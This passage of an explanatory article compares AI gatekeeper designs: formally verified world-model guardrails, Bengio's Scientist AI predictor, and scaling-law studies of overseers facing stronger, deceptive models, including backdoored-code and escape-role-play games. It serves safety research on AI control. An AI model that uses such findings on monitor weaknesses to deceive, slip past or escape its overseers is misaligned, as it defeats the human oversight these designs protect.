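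This design takes advantage of proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding the proof may take a very capable AI system, but nobody has to trust that system, because a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof. Where a full proof is not feasible, the verifier can instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible designs by how much safety each would provide. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Level 2 covers natural-language rules interpreted by an opaque AI system, which is how Claude Code's gatekeeper works. Their scale for verification runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing at the bottom. Strong guarantees require at least level 8, where developers know how much of the system's possible behaviour they have not yet covered.

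### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by a known amount. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

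For 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.1%, this is only about 37%. To guarantee 99%, ε has to be about 0.001%. The formula gives a minimum, since an error in the model doesn't always lead to harm, but it shows how accurate the model must be for an agent to work for long.

They also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough for the plan to work, in which case people should be able to build a good enough world model too. This is less convincing when the primary model is more capable than the people and the gatekeeper. The primary model may predict the world well using knowledge that nobody can extract from its weights, while the gatekeeper relies on a cruder world model that people can read. Another of their replies is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.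 That is true, and an advantage over a prompted gatekeeper, but the assumptions can still be wrong.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and readable. They suggest specifying a set of things people might do and proving that the system is safe whichever of these people do. A larger set makes the guarantee more robust but leaves fewer useful actions that anyone can prove safe.

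The safety specification can fail in a similar way. "No line carries more than its limit" is easy to write mathematically, but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is not. Designers can use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a capable system may find a way to satisfy it that still does harm. The world model also has to be accurate about the right things. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe to rely on, since errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way a planner uses it.

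A commenter on davidad's early draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, raised a version of the regress objection. Finding a plan that provably satisfies the specification might require building and aligning a very capable AI system, which was the original problem. That system would also, in effect, be searching for harmful plans that pass the proof. The draft addresses this by requiring a plan to be safe under every model in a set of world models, so that for any harmful plan, at least one model predicts the harm. The commenter thought the proposal relied heavily on this requirement, and that a small example should be possible if the idea was sound. Davidad has since called the draft largely outdated.

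ARIA has moved away from building the gatekeeper. Technical Area 2 of the programme was meant to develop a general-purpose version of this workflow. ARIA (2025) published an interview explaining that it had stopped choosing a team for that work, and the *Safeguarded AI* page lists the area as cancelled. ARIA also broadened another part of the programme. According to the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, that part is building open-source tools for "fleets of AI agents" to produce formally verified software and other artefacts. ARIA will apply the tools to cybersecurity first. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

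ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of frontier AI. Its thesis cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a task estimated to take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If AI agents can write and verify software that fast, people can use proofs widely without waiting for a model of the whole world. A proof about a program needs a much smaller world model than a proof about an economy. The change leaves the original gatekeeper design without a demonstration, though it doesn't show that the design was impossible.

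### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Bengio's alternative still predicts harm but doesn't require a formal proof. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts the world without acting in it. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability crossed a threshold.

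The estimate has to allow for the predictor not knowing which theory of the world is correct. Suppose nine theories put the risk of an action at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow the action if it used the average and block it if it used the highest estimate. If one of the ten theories is correct, the true risk can't be higher than the highest estimate, but a guardrail that always uses that estimate will block a great deal. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) derives limits on the risk between the average and the highest estimate. These limits hold only with a certain probability, which is generally lower for tighter limits.

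Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* how training could produce such a predictor. They would start by rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. If a forum post says that a mushroom is safe to eat, the data would record that someone wrote this, with the source and date. The predictor then has to estimate whether the mushroom is safe, which is one possible explanation for the post. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue the post as its writer would, and may pick up human goals in the process.

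Second, training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers therefore couldn't choose between versions by their results in use, as developers of other gatekeepers can. Even choosing the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release could favour a predictor that makes its own forecasts come true. Developers could still add the outcomes to the data for a later training run.

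In this design, the guardrail divides the odds of harm if an answer or action goes ahead by the odds if it doesn't, and blocks it when the natural logarithm of that ratio exceeds a threshold, α. Suppose α is 1 and an action raises the chance of a data leak from 1% to 5%. The odds rise 5.2-fold, from 1/99 to 5/95, and the logarithm is about 1.65, so the guardrail blocks the action. If the action instead raises the chance from 50% to 60%, the odds rise only 1.5-fold and the logarithm is 0.41, so the guardrail allows it. The guardrail therefore blocks an action that adds four percentage points of risk and allows one that adds ten, even though the second would count as worse under a threshold based on expected harm.

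The main result is an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose use would cause harm despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when possible predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, before training has favoured some over others. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

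Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way. If harm required 30 independent underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, the probability of all 30 would be 10⁻³⁰. But the errors may not be independent, because one learned habit, such as underrating the danger of anything that looks like routine maintenance, could produce all 30. The argument therefore depends on such habits being rare and on training not favouring them by accident. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both, but they have not measured either in a real system.

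The theorem also covers only part of what a gatekeeper needs. It addresses the regress objection, because it concerns a predictor that develops hidden goals. It does not cover prompt injection or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Mistakes of the latter kind are the ones to expect from a gatekeeper less capable than the model it checks.

Ball and colleagues (2025) criticised the guardrail proposal, which accepts that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. They ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted system. One answer is that the guardrail is a predictor, which is trustworthy because it doesn't act, so people would still need something else to do the work. But software could query the predictor for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carry it out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that the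 organisation is researching agents built on the predictor, and notes that the safety argument does not by itself cover them.

So far the results are theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the training data must achieve but give no algorithm for doing it, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the underlying assumptions. In July, the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero for training and evaluating the main components (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can compare a Scientist AI's misses and false blocks with those of an ordinary gatekeeper.

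### What happens as the gap widens

Some deployed gatekeepers already supervise more capable models. Claude Code's default gatekeeper, Claude Sonnet 5, can review commands from Opus 5 or Fable 5. This works reasonably well because most of its decisions concern what the user asked for, and the primary model is seldom trying to deceive it. A stronger gatekeeper would still do better. OpenAI found this when it tested models for Codex's reviewer, but it published no figures for the difference.

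Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the gap matters when the stronger model is an opponent. They had language models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They rated each model in both roles with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. An overseer with score *G* beats an opponent with score *H* with probability

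1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal scores, each side has a 50% chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers they prefer.

They also estimated the success rate of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which people then trust to check an even stronger one. Every step has to work, so if each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. The last column gives the estimates for a final model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the best number of steps.

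| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden function in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | Overseer | 9.4% |

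Debate has the highest figure, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so 10% is above chance, though still far too low for a safeguard.

These percentages are extrapolations from lines fitted to the results of single games. In the code game, even the strongest opponents won about half the time at most against the weakest overseers. More capable opponents did better there mainly because more of their hidden functions worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot than those of weaker opponents. The researchers had also instructed the models to deceive, in simplified settings, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often a real gatekeeper would fail, but better evidence that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task.

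It also suggests that upgrading the gatekeeper whenever the primary model improves may not be enough. Suppose each point of general ability adds half a point to the overseer's score in some task and a full point to the opponent's, and they start with equal scores. After both gain 800 points of general ability, the overseer is 400 points behind in the task and wins only 9% of the time, although the gap in general ability hasn't changed. If the rates were reversed, the overseer would win 91% of the time.

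Of the four games, only Backdoor Code followed the less favourable pattern. Outside these games, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Developers can narrow the capability gap by using the newest model as its own gatekeeper, but Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A gatekeeper strong enough to follow the primary model's work may therefore be more likely to share its blind spots. A small verified program does not share them, but it can judge only actions whose effects someone has modelled.
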